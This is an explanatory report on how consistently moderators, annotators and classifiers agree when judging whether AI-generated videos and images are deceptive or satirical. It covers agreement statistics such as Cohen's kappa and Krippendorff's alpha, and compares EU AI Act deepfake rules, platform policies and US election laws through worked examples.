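# Agreement between People and Classifiers on Whether AI Media Deceives

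## What is being judged and how agreement is measured

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that someone has generated or substantially altered with software, today mostly AI. Some synthetic media deceive people, and some are satire, art or fiction. Platforms, regulators and researchers rely on several kinds of judge to tell these apart: moderators, who decide for a platform whether a post breaks its rules; annotators, who label posts for research or to train software; and classifiers, programs that sort posts into categories. A platform can enforce a rule against deceptive synthetic media evenly only if its judges mostly reach the same verdict on the same post. Researchers measure this agreement with a few statistics. Judges also disagree because they understand the question differently, which cannot be detected from an agreement statistic alone.

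### Four questions about one clip

On August 2, 2025, the TikTok account realscarytok posted a video styled as a TV news report about Mark and Jennifer Patterson, a fictional couple rescued after 25 years lost at sea. The caption opened with the news in capital letters and ended with a run of hashtags, with the words "ai satire news" in the middle and seven tags on either side. The video drew more than 4.2 million views in two days. Tereszcuk (2025), in a Lead Stories fact check titled *FAKE TV News Report Describes Fictional Couple 'Mark and Jennifer Patterson'*, concluded that the clip was made with AI and that the account had described it that way.

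Whether this post is deceptive or creative depends on four separate questions: whether the maker used AI (origin), whether the result looks real (realism), whether it would mislead the people who see it (effect), and whether the maker meant to mislead them (intent). Origin is easy to judge here because the account disclosed that it used AI and had tagged similar videos "#veo3", after Google's video generator. Anyone can form a view on realism by watching. Effect is harder to judge because the millions of views don't show how many people believed the video, and the answer depends on which viewers a judge has in mind. The caption supports two readings of intent. The maker wrote "satire", but put the word where few people scrolling past would notice it, under a headline that presents the story as fact.

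The four answers split differently for other clips. An eight-second video from June 2025 shows a reporter in a yellow raincoat and a motorcyclist who drops into a flooded pothole, with the logo of Google's generator in the corner. Annie Lab's *AI video made with Google model confused internet users* (2025) rated it false because people had taken it for real television news. An article on AI newscasts by the German broadcaster DW gave a clip that is quite possibly the same one, showing a synthetic anchor in front of a pothole that swallows motorcycles, as an example of parody. The two verdicts are compatible because Annie Lab judged the video's effect and DW judged its maker's intent.

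Even a single question may lack a yes-or-no answer. DW's *Content farm videos on Merz, Starmer and Trump* (2025) covers a TikTok video that falsely claimed the German government had fixed the price of gasoline at €3 a liter. The video combined real pictures of Chancellor Friedrich Merz with an AI voice-over, so the answer to whether it was AI-generated is "partly". The profile that posted it carried the notice "All videos are satire and do not contain any real statements whatsoever." Some commenters treated such videos as a joke, but many took them seriously. An analyst at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, suspected that the makers mostly wanted income, in which case they may not have cared whether anyone believed the videos.

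Asking the maker does not always settle intent either. In December 2025 a fake news report of a coup in France drew more than 12 million views. Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French 'coup' video has no regrets* (2025) reports that the video's 17-year-old maker told the news agency AFP he made it for advertising money, then added, "I also created this video to scare people". The effect is better documented than the motive. According to Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French 'coup'*, an African president who had seen the video contacted Emmanuel Macron out of concern. When Macron wanted the video removed, Facebook replied that it broke no rule, which is a separate question from its intent or effect.

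Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, examined 500 ordinary posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and found that 177 were wholly or partly generated or manipulated. Only 75 of those were deepfakes in the sense of EU law, meaning roughly that they resemble real or plausible people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Many of the rest were infographics and illustrations, or showed things that could not exist. If one judge reported which posts were synthetic and another reported which were deepfakes, they would disagree on 102 of the 500 posts even if neither made a mistake.

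### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two judges give the same label. With three or more judges, there are two ways to calculate it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, counts only the items on which all annotators agree. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics for language research, compares annotators in pairs. If two of three judges call a post deceptive, the post scores zero by the first method and one third by the second.

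Both counts ignore luck. Two judges who clear nearly everything will match on most posts even if neither has looked at them. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Multiplying the rates at which the two judges use each label, then adding the products over all labels, gives p_e. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means the judges agree less often than expected by chance.

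Suppose two judges each label two batches of 100 posts as deceptive or not. Deceptive posts are rare in one batch and make up half of the other.

| | Rare category | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Both say deceptive | 5 | 45 |
| Both say not deceptive | 85 | 45 |
| Only judge A says deceptive | 5 | 5 |
| Only judge B says deceptive | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement, p_e | 0.82 | 0.50 |
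| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.447 | 0.801 |

In the rare batch, each judge calls 10 posts deceptive and 90 not, so p_e = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 and κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. In the even batch, each judge uses each label half the time, so p_e = 0.50 and κ = (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80. The two faultless judges above, one looking for synthetic posts and one for deepfakes, match on just under 80% of the posts. Their kappa is 0.49, and someone who saw only that number would probably think both judges needed retraining.

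Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead. The formula is α = 1 − D_o/D_e. Here D_o measures how much the judges actually disagreed, and D_e measures how much they would disagree if they had assigned the same labels at random. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a short form for two judges and two labels, α = 1 − (n − 1)d/(n₀n₁), where n is the total number of labels from both judges, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of each kind, and d is the number of posts on which the judges disagree. For the rare batch, α = 1 − (199 × 10)/(180 × 20) = 0.447. In an example from the paper, two observers match on six of ten items, but alpha is only 0.095.

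James treats alpha and Cohen's kappa as equivalent for two annotators with no labels missing, but they differ slightly because alpha pools the two judges' labels. Suppose judge A flagged and judge B cleared all ten split posts in the rare batch, so that A flagged 15 posts in total and B flagged 5. Alpha stays at 0.447 because the pooled labels have not changed. Kappa rises slightly, to 0.46, because expected chance agreement is lower when it is calculated from each judge's own flagging rate.

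Alpha also works with any number of judges. It can handle missing labels because it compares only the labels each post received and drops posts with just one. This suits crowdsourcing. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026), for example, each worker session covered only 4 of the 48 videos in a set, and each video collected ten judgments. Alpha can also count small disagreements as less serious than large ones, which helps when judges rate posts on a scale from plain joke to plain deception. The choice of scale matters a good deal. When Krippendorff treated one set of labels as unordered categories, as ranks and as evenly spaced numbers, he got alphas of 0.743, 0.815 and 0.849.

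### Why rare categories lower kappa

Kappa equals 1 − (1 − p_o)/(1 − p_e), or one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Both batches in the table have 10% observed disagreement. In the evenly split batch, chance would produce 50% disagreement, so the observed amount is one fifth of that and kappa is 0.80. In the batch where nearly every post is harmless, chance would produce only 18%, so the observed amount is more than half of that and kappa is below 0.50. To reach a kappa of 0.80 in this second batch, the judges would have to agree on more than 96 posts out of 100.

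Rijsbosch and colleagues had coders label posts in pairs. For one type of on-screen AI mark, the coders agreed 99.6% of the time, but kappa was 0.00. This could happen if one coder marked two posts out of 453 and the other marked none. For AI disclosures in text overlaid on the picture, agreement was 98.0% and kappa was 0.17.

Researchers disagree about how to handle this. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers for safety, reports percent agreement alongside kappa and alpha because a dominant label can deflate the corrected figures even when judges mostly match. Other statisticians have estimated chance agreement differently. Bennett's S, which assumes that all labels are equally likely, is 0.80 for both batches. Gwet's AC1, which was designed to stay stable when labels are lopsided,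 is 0.88 for the rare batch, higher than for the even one. The same pair of judges labelling the same 100 posts can therefore score 0.44, 0.80 or 0.88, depending on how chance agreement is estimated.

For enforcement, the low figure is more informative because the rare posts are the ones a platform acts on. In the rare batch, at least one judge called 15 posts deceptive, but both did so for only 5 of them. If judge A flags a post in that batch, judge B agrees half the time, compared with nine times in ten in the even batch. The judges' agreement on the 85 posts they both cleared does little for a person whose joke was removed. The 0.00 from *Drowning in AI Slop* rests on only two posts, so it supports no conclusion.

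Kappa is also less precise when a label is rare. The usual rough formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.12 to 0.77 for the rare batch and 0.68 to 0.92 for the even batch. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for the qualitative research software ATLAS.ti, gives a rule of thumb that a sample should be large enough to yield five agreements on each label by chance alone. If each judge uses a label for one post in ten, that takes 500 posts.

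Kappa depends on the sample as well as the judges. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected some posts with keywords about AI and others with keywords such as "war" and "police". Deepfakes made up 32% of the AI group and 11% of the others. Equally careful judges would tend to get a lower kappa on the posts about war and police, and a lower one still on an ordinary feed. Laboratory studies often balance their categories, so their kappas will tend to be higher than the same judges would get on a platform.

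### How much agreement is enough

Krippendorff developed alpha for content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and broadcasts. The standard associated with him is an alpha of at least 0.800, with tentative conclusions allowed from 0.667. The other common standard comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which labels kappa below 0 as poor, 0 to 0.20 as slight, 0.21 to 0.40 as fair, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, and anything higher as almost perfect.

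Landis and Koch called the divisions behind their kappa labels "clearly arbitrary". They wanted a consistent vocabulary for discussing one example, in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patients' records into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis. The neurologists gave the same grade to 64 of 149 Winnipeg patients and 33 of 69 New Orleans patients, with kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. Researchers in fields unrelated to neurology have since adopted the labels.

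A kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale and "good" on a later version by the statistician Douglas Altman. It meets the 0.6 threshold for acceptable agreement in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, but by Krippendorff's standard it is too low even for tentative conclusions. Researchers can choose, even unintentionally, the scale that makes their agreement look best. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how people choose between texts, reports an alpha of 0.25 as "fair", the Landis and Koch term, and notes that this is in the usual range for subjective tasks, though the data would fall below Krippendorff's cut-off.

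Measured agreement also depends on which posts are included. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) included every text and reports alphas of 0.68 and 0.72 for its two weakest categories, just above the threshold for tentative conclusions. An earlier study in the same area first discarded the sentences on which most annotators could not agree. Dropping ambiguous posts from a study of satire and deception would remove most of what makes the question hard.

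James reports a broader objection from researchers who think any fixed threshold is too rigid for subjective work and would rather compare a result with what a repeat of the same task produces. The University of York's teaching page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* makes the main point, that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used. That favors a strict standard here, because a moderator's single label may remove someone's post, whereas a researcher who averages ten annotators can tolerate a fair amount of noise in each.

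### Reliability and validity

All these statistics measure reliability, which is how consistently independent judges, or one judge on two occasions, give the same label. Validity is how well the label captures what it is meant to capture, and high reliability does not guarantee it. If a platform told its moderators to treat any account with the word "satire" in its profile as creative, agreement would be close to perfect, but the moderators would treat the account behind the Merz video as creative, along with any content farm that added the word to its profile.

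Judges can also agree with each other and be wrong. Soprano and colleagues asked crowd workers whether a video was authentic or manipulated. Workers who called it manipulated also had to say whether the change was in the sound, the picture or both, and roughly when it appeared. Workers rarely called an authentic video manipulated, but they missed many manipulations, and combining the ten judgments on each video could not identify the manipulated ones that most workers missed.

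This study could detect the error because its videos came from datasets that record which ones had been altered. Questions of origin have a true answer, even when it is hard to find. To check a verdict on effect, a researcher would have to show the post to the relevant audience and see what people believed. Checking a verdict on intent requires knowing the maker's motives, and the French coup video suggests that even an interview may reveal two. Disputes about deception are therefore hardest to settle when a rule relies on intent, and a high kappa in those cases may mean only that the judges make the same guess.

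### Why judges disagree

Some disagreements are simple mistakes, and annotators can correct most of them by looking again. Rijsbosch and colleagues had only moderate agreement on some parts of the deepfake test before they discussed their differences, and they attributed this partly to annotation errors. Tired or hurried annotators make more of these errors, although James points out that time pressure can also raise agreement for a bad reason, by pushing people toward the same superficial answer.

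Judges also disagree when some of them lack context. The satire notice on the Merz account was on its profile, so a judge who watches only the video never sees it. Reposting makes this worse. When a false claim about a nightly curfew in Britain spread from TikTok to Facebook and X, people there saw it without the original account. Rijsbosch and colleagues settled some of their disagreements by searching the web and inspecting the accounts behind the posts, which a moderator with a long queue may have no time to do.

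When rules are vague, judges have to fill the gaps. The European Commission's guidance gave Rijsbosch and colleagues little help with videos that combine synthetic and non-synthetic clips, so they added a rule to their codebook, the written definitions and examples that annotators follow. It told annotators to judge the video as a whole, with particular attention to the opening, which viewers see before they scroll away. Without that rule, two careful annotators could easily have disagreed about the same video.

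After all this, some judges will still differ because they draw the line in different places. The neurologists had the same records and four grades, yet one diagnosed certain multiple sclerosis in the Winnipeg patients 84 times and the other 44. With satire, the line depends partly on values, such as how many confused viewers are acceptable for the sake of a joke and whose confusion counts. James cites research that found large differences between countries in what people label as hate speech, and warns that a like-minded group of experts may agree closely while sharing a bias. More training can make judges who draw the line differently agree, but only by teaching some of them to apply a view they do not hold. Many researchers now prefer to keep the spread of answers as a "soft label", for example 60% deceptive and 40% not. A kappa of 0.44 doesn't show whether the disagreement comes from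 slips, missing context, a vague rule or a real difference in values, and more care would remove only the slips.

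## What laws and platform rules ask a judge to decide

Laws and platform rules on synthetic media draw on the same four criteria of origin, realism, effect and intent, but few use all four. Two careful judges applying different rules can therefore reach different verdicts on the same post without either making a mistake.

### The EU's definition of a deepfake

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required people who use AI professionally to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. On July 20, the European Commission published *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) to help regulators and companies apply this rule. The full text, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret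 the Act authoritatively.

The duty falls on "deployers", meaning people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. This excludes people who make a clip as a purely personal, non-professional activity and platforms that only host what others made.

Article 3(60) of the Act defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content that AI has generated or manipulated, that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The Commission splits this into four criteria, all of which the content must meet:

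- **Resemblance.** The content must be highly similar to its subject. The deployer decides this case by case, comparing distinctive features.
- **Existing.** Despite the word, the subject need not be real. It is enough that it could plausibly exist or have existed. Flying humans, dragons and elephants driving cars fall outside if they have no potential to mislead.
- **Persons, objects, places, entities or events.** This excludes very little. "Entities" covers animals, and "persons" covers voices and invented but realistic avatars.
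- **False appearance.** Content is authentic if it is what it purports to be in its source or making, and truthful if its facts are right. Seeming falsely to be either one is enough.

The Pattersons, the invented couple in the TikTok news report, would meet the "existing" criterion because such a couple could exist. Judges must therefore decide on origin, realism and effect. They need not decide whether the deployer meant to deceive anyone, because the Commission treats the test as objective. A comedian who posts a realistic joke in good faith may therefore have made a deepfake. A fake too crude to fool anybody is not a deepfake, even if a fraudster made it.

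The effect criterion is the hardest to apply consistently. Under the Act's separate duty for chatbots, the judge considers whether an average person would realise they are talking to one. For deepfakes, the Commission rejects that test and tells judges to consider the whole audience that the deployer could reasonably foresee. If children, elderly people or people who know little about AI are likely to see the content, it may meet the criterion even if it would mislead only that group. The guidelines don't specify how many people in the group must be at risk. Two judges could agree on every detail of a clip and still reach different decisions because one pictures the account's regular followers and the other pictures a ten-year-old.

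Context can also take content out of the definition. Cinema audiences don't expect backgrounds to be authentic, so ordinary special effects don't make a film a deepfake, but a de-aged actor or a digital replica of a dead one probably does. Some of the Commission's contrasting examples are similar. An advertisement can show a real car against an AI-generated landscape as long as the car looks as it does in life, but an AI image that makes the product more appealing than the real one is a deepfake. Cloning the voices of a podcast's regular presenters produces a deepfake, while using an AI voice for an audiobook's fictional characters does not, provided nobody is deceived about who is narrating. Photorealistic content is more likely to count as a deepfake, but photorealism doesn't settle the question.

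### The lighter duty for creative works

A deployer must still disclose a deepfake that forms part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. This rule is the closest the Act comes to the choice between deceptive and creative, and it makes intent relevant again. The Commission describes satirical works as intended to criticise society, politics, business or public figures through humour, and artistic works as created for the purpose of art. "Creative" is broader and covers any work that involves creative choices and is not mainly functional or technical.

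The word "evidently" means that the nature of the work must be clear to the people exposed to it, so a sincere purpose that viewers cannot detect does not count. Judges look at style (exaggeration, for example), whether the place of publication is associated with satire or fiction, and what the audience expects. The Commission excludes work whose nature may be unclear or ambiguous. A piece that is both informative and creative counts as informative, so the ordinary labelling duty applies.

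The examples that qualify include a film with a de-aged actor, AI music in the style of an existing artist, a game with simulations of real people, and an image that places a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock a policy. Those that do not qualify include a teleshopping-style video with synthetic customers, images made with no satirical or fictional purpose that show celebrities doing things they never did, and realistic AI videos of Holocaust scenes on social media.

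A satirical clip counts as a deepfake only if it could mislead some foreseeable viewers, but it qualifies for the lighter duty only if its satirical nature is evident to viewers, and these conditions are in some tension. A film can meet both, because people who know they are watching fiction may still believe that the actor's young face is real. A joke in the form of a news clip is less likely to meet both, because someone who takes the footage as authentic has usually missed the joke as well. The same confused minority that makes the clip a deepfake may also make it too ambiguous for the lighter duty. Read strictly, the guidelines leave a fairly narrow range of satire eligible for the lighter duty, between clips that fool nobody, which need no label, and clips that need the full one.

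*CoP Transparency of AI generated content* (2026) sets out what the lighter duty permits in practice. It is a voluntary code, and its deepfake section came from a working group that Anja Bechmann chaired. For an ordinary deepfake video, signatories show a label with the letters "AI" on the content itself, at the start and, where possible, at intervals. For a creative work, they may put the label beside the frame, in a description or in the credits, as long as people can notice it at first exposure without clicking anything. The words "ai satire news" in the middle of fourteen hashtags would probably not meet even this lighter duty.

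### Platform rules

One of Meta's two tests covers only origin and realism. Its *Misinformation* policy requires people to disclose when photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio was digitally created or altered. Under a Meta help page that predates December 2026, a realistic video of people walking around an outdoor market needed a label, but a cartoon-style landscape did not. An image of a person riding a bull was also exempt, because the rule did not cover images. Meta extended the rule to photorealistic still images on December 2, 2026, according to *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (EconoTimes, 2026).

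Meta now reduces the reach of unlabelled AI-generated posts and will stop recommending accounts to new people if they repeatedly omit labels, according to *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The creator can add the label or ask for a review. Meta exempts minor edits and content that is obviously unreal, such as animated dramas about fruit. The second exemption depends on how the content looks, so a joke told with lifelike footage would not clearly qualify.

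The second test is for the "High Risk" label, as it is called by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Meta may apply this label to realistic synthetic or altered media when the risk of "materially deceiving the public" about an important public matter is especially high. A moderator has to judge the media's likely effect on the public and whether the topic is important enough. The moderator doesn't consider intent, and the policy mentions satire only in remarking that people often use misinformation harmlessly, in humor or exaggeration. The Board found in *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* and in another decision that Meta had wrongly left this label off a video. It has since condemned Meta's deepfake rules as a whole, as Bell (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*.

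Meta adopted these tests after a case that depended only on whether AI had been used. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted footage of President Biden and his granddaughter, looped so that an exchange of "I Voted" stickers looked like inappropriate touching. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), the Board agreed that the clip did not break the manipulated media policy of the time, because the editor had not used AI. The Board recommended labels instead of removal, and Meta began labelling much more widely in May 2024. Over 29 days that October, Facebook users saw the "AI info" label on more than 360 million pieces of content. Software can apply labels on that scale by reading users' disclosures and the signals that AI tools leave in files, but no such signal shows whether a clip will deceive people.

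TikTok's rules have moved toward requiring a judgment about the effect of media. The TikTok (2024) guidelines required a label on realistic AI or edited media and banned fake authoritative sources, fake crisis events, and public figures falsely shown in certain contexts, even with a label. In 2025 the company replaced that list with a ban on content "misleading about matters of public importance or harmful to individuals", according to MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation*. A version of the clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* keeps both the labelling requirement and the broader ban.

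The newer wording covers more kinds of harm, but it probably makes agreement harder. Moderators can often see that a clip imitates a news bulletin, but they need more judgment to decide what misleads people and which matters are of public importance. For example, the Patterson video plainly copied a TV news report, so a moderator could have treated it as a fake authoritative source under the old wording. Under the new wording, though, a couple lost at sea is hardly a matter of public importance.

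TikTok's *Misleading and false content* lists minor AI edits that advertisers don't have to disclose, such as adjusting the lighting, removing noise or changing a background. The European Commission treats such edits similarly in most advertisements but not in news, where substantial AI editing of a photograph's background may create a deepfake. The two rules would lead to different results for the same edit because TikTok's list is based on the type of edit, while the EU test depends on how viewers interpret it.

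In March 2024, YouTube began requiring creators to disclose altered or synthetic content that a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene or event. Animation and other clearly unrealistic material are exempt. The rule combines how realistic the content looks with whether viewers could mistake it for real. People can separately ask YouTube to remove AI imitations of their face or voice, and reviewers of those requests consider whether the clip is parody.

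Twitter's February 2020 policy came closer than any of these to covering both intent and effect. Moderators had to decide whether someone had significantly altered or fabricated the media, whether the user had shared it deceptively, and whether it was likely to cause serious harm. A post that met all three conditions was likely to come down, and one that met only some could receive a label. To judge whether sharing was deceptive, moderators considered the tweet's text, the user's profile and any linked websites. Twitter's April 2023 revision kept the three conditions and exempted memes and satire unless they caused significant confusion about the media's authenticity. This limit makes the satire exemption depend on effect, much as the word "evidently" does in the EU.

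### US election laws

American states have legislated mainly about elections, and they differ on how the maker's purpose matters. A 2019 Texas law defines a deepfake video as one made "with the intent to deceive" that appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen, so it doesn't cover a parodist who can show they had no such intent. Minnesota's 2023 law covers depictions so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them, if the maker also meant to injure a candidate or influence an election. Political satirists often hope to influence an election, so whether this law covers their work can depend on whether a reasonable person would believe it.

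California's AB 2839, a 2024 law against materially deceptive election content, allowed satire and parody only with a notice identifying them as such, in text at least as large as the largest other text on screen. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad with an AI imitation of her voice, sued the state and said the notice would fill his screen. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 as a violation of the First Amendment. That same month he struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

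In January 2025 a federal judge declined to block Minnesota's law and found that Kohls lacked standing to challenge it, because his videos carried a parody label and a reasonable person would not take them for real. His voluntary label kept the videos outside Minnesota's definition, whereas California's law was unconstitutional partly because its compulsory label burdened satirists.

| Rule | Origin | Realism | Effect | Intent |
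|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU deepfake definition | AI only | Yes | Yes, on the foreseeable audience | No |
| EU lighter duty | Already a deepfake | Already a deepfake | Is the genre evident to viewers? | Yes, in the purpose of satire and art |
| Meta disclosure duty | AI or other digital tools | Yes | No | No |
| Meta "High Risk" label | AI or other digital tools | Yes | Yes, on matters of public importance | No |
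| TikTok labelling duty | AI or editing | Yes | No | No |
| TikTok ban | AI | Not stated | Yes | No |
| Twitter, 2020 | Any significant alteration | No | Likely harm | Deceptive sharing |
| Texas, 2019 | Any video | Yes | No | Yes, to deceive |
| Minnesota, 2023 | Technical means | Yes | Would a reasonable person believe it? | Yes, to injure a candidate or sway a vote |

### How researchers define a deepfake

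Researchers disagree about what a deepfake is at least as much as lawmakers do, and their definitions shape the datasets used to train and test classifiers. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, took the 1,000 most relevant papers from a Google Scholar search and kept 826 after filtering. Of these, 659 defined the term explicitly or implicitly, and 167 discussed deepfakes without a clear definition.

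They sorted the definitions in three ways. The first was by identity, meaning whether the maker replaces one person with another, alters a person who remains recognisable, or invents someone. The second was by whether the intent is deceptive, and the third was by whether the change affects the whole identity or scene or only selected features. A paper could fall under more than one heading.

| Dimension | Category | Papers | Share of 659 |
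|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | One person replaces another | 628 | 95.3% |
| | Same person, altered | 60 | 9.1% |
| | Wholly invented person | 39 | 5.9% |
| Intent | Deceptive | 624 | 94.7% |
| | Non-deceptive | 110 | 16.7% |
| Extent of change | Whole identity or scene | 519 | 78.8% |
| | Selected features | 193 | 29.3% |

The typical definition of a deepfake, which appears in 470 papers, is a deceptive swap of a whole identity. Under the EU's definition, by contrast, an invented person qualifies if they could plausibly exist, intent is irrelevant, and altering one feature is enough if it changes what viewers believe. The Pattersons would be deepfakes under EU law but not under the definitions in most of the literature. Of 659 papers, 624 discussed deceptive uses and 110 discussed non-deceptive ones, so at least 75 discussed both, and "deepfake" may not imply deceit even within a single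 paper.

The percentages come from a language model, DeepSeek-R1, which extracted and classified the definitions. Liu and colleagues checked by hand the 120 papers where the model's stated reasoning did not match its answer, but that check would miss any paper where the reasoning matched a wrong answer. The percentages are reliable enough to show that deceptive face swaps dominate, but a gap of a few points between the smaller categories would mean little.

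### Three hard examples

Suppose a professional comedy account posts an unlabelled, photorealistic AI video in which a finance minister announces a tax on garden gnomes. Under the EU test, origin and resemblance are clear, so the outcome depends on whether some foreseeable viewers would believe the clip. If none would, it is not a deepfake and needs no label. If some would, it is a deepfake, and the missing label is a breach even if the clip qualifies as evident satire, because the lighter duty for satire still requires disclosure. If the minister instead announced a fixed gasoline price, as in the Merz video, a judge would find it much easier to imagine a viewer who believes the clip.

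Meta's moderators have to decide whether "obviously not real" refers to how the footage looks or to its story, because the footage looks real but the story is absurd. The examples Harrison Dupré gives suggest it refers to how the footage looks, in which case the clip needs a label. TikTok's labelling duty also requires one. Under the Texas definition, a judge would look at whether the comedian intended to deceive, and the account's history of jokes would be good evidence that they did not.

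A satirical clip can lose its caption when someone reposts it, as happened in July 2024 when Elon Musk shared Kohls's parody video on X without noting that it was a parody. In the EU, the maker of such a clip is responsible for the audience they could reasonably foresee through the channels they chose, and the Commission does not expect them to anticipate what third parties do beyond that. The person who reposts the clip is not a deployer, because they had no authority over the use of AI, and neither is the platform. The repost may therefore mislead far more people than the original did without anyone having breached Article 50(4).

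The code of practice makes this more likely. Signatories embed labels in ordinary deepfakes partly so that the labels survive screenshots and clipping, but they may put a satirical work's label beside the frame, where a repost loses it. The code only encourages signatories to work with distributors to preserve it. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, fills some of the gap by listing prominent marking of realistic fakes, whatever tool made them, among the measures that very large platforms may take to reduce risks.

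Platform rules apply to the new post. Meta requires disclosure from whoever posts the content, and a moderator considering the "High Risk" label would judge the clip as its new audience sees it. Twitter's old test also treated the two posts differently, because the original maker had not shared the media deceptively and the reposter may have. A judge who receives only the video file cannot apply any of these rules properly, because the file is the same in both posts.

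Suppose a filmmaker has no footage of a mining disaster and uses AI to generate a sequence that looks like old newsreel. The sequence may be true to the historical record in every detail, but it falsely appears authentic if viewers take it for archive film. The Commission lists inauthentic depictions in documentaries among the uses of AI likely to create a deepfake. Documentaries can sometimes count as evidently creative, but this one mainly informs, so the ordinary label applies. A feature film about the same disaster, with the same shots, could put its disclosure in the opening credits.

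Small choices of style can change how the rules classify AI media. In the Commission's examples, an AI-generated cartoon based on an existing image of a historical event is not a deepfake, and neither is a science program with an animated background of retreating glaciers. On Meta, the newsreel sequence would need the ordinary disclosure because it looks real. Whether it would get the "High Risk" label is less certain, because the policy's phrase "materially deceiving" can be read two ways. One moderator might say that the sequence deceives the public about a matter of public importance, since people believe they are seeing the disaster itself, while another might say that nobody has come away with a false belief about what happened.

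## Trained annotators applying a written definition

Agreement should be easiest to reach when a few trained people apply one written definition and have time to look things up. Rijsbosch and colleagues applied the EU's definition of a deepfake under these conditions. Three of the researchers turned the European Commission's four criteria into a codebook and labelled 500 posts with it. When pairs of them independently decided whether a post was a deepfake, they agreed 84.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.68. This is useful evidence about the EU definition but weak evidence about telling deception from satire, because the codebook left out most of what separates the two.

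### How the annotators worked

At the end of August 2026, the team collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube using 20 search keywords. Fifteen keywords were on risky topics such as war, migrants and police, and five were about AI. The team then drew a random sample of 125 posts per platform, 100 from the risk keywords and 25 from the AI keywords. The three annotators had already revised the codebook several times on other posts. All three labelled the first 50 posts independently and discussed their differences. Changing pairs of annotators then labelled each remaining post independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

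For each post, the annotators first labeled the picture as fully generated or manipulated, partly generated or manipulated, showing no signs of either, or unclear. Unless they chose "no signs", they then answered yes, no or unclear to each of the four EU criteria. A post counted as a deepfake only if all four answers were yes, and a single no ruled it out. Finally, for every post, they recorded any visible AI marks, such as a generator's watermark.

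Annotators called a post synthetic only if it showed clear signs, such as impossible physics, garbled lettering or a missing shadow. When applying the EU criteria, however, they answered yes if in doubt, and they imagined a viewer with little digital literacy who watches once at normal speed. Specifying the viewer removes disagreement about which audience to consider, a question the Commission's guidelines leave open.

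### Agreement on each criterion

The table gives agreement before the annotators discussed their differences. Alpha and kappa are almost identical for the later posts.

| Question | First 50 posts: agreement | Alpha | Later posts: agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it generated or manipulated? | 74.0% | 0.55 | 83.0% | 0.68 |
| How was it probably made? | 87.0% | 0.51 | 85.1% | 0.59 |
| Does it show a person, object, place, entity or event? | 96.3% | 0.72 | 91.0% | 0.49 |
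| Does the subject exist, or could it plausibly? | 90.7% | 0.74 | 81.3% | 0.58 |
| Does it closely resemble the subject? | 98.1% | 0.92 | 78.4% | 0.55 |
| Would it falsely appear authentic or truthful? | 82.1% | 0.60 | 89.1% | 0.67 |
| Is it a deepfake? | 85.2% | 0.68 | 84.3% | 0.68 |
| Does it carry an AI provider's watermark? | 94.7% | 0.48 | 98.7% | 0.83 |

The pairs labelled 453 later posts, but the figures for the deepfake label seem to rest on far fewer, because annotators considered the EU criteria only for posts they had marked as generated, manipulated or unclear. The published percentages for the deepfake label and the first three criteria all fit a base of 134 posts, which would mean that the pairs agreed on the deepfake label for 113 and split on 21. If one annotator saw an AI image and the other saw an ordinary photograph, only the first answered the deepfake question, so their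 disagreement lowered the 83.0% but not the 84.3%. The 84.3% therefore covers only posts that both annotators thought were, or might be, synthetic. A platform would have to deal with disagreement over whether a post is synthetic as well as over whether it is a deepfake.

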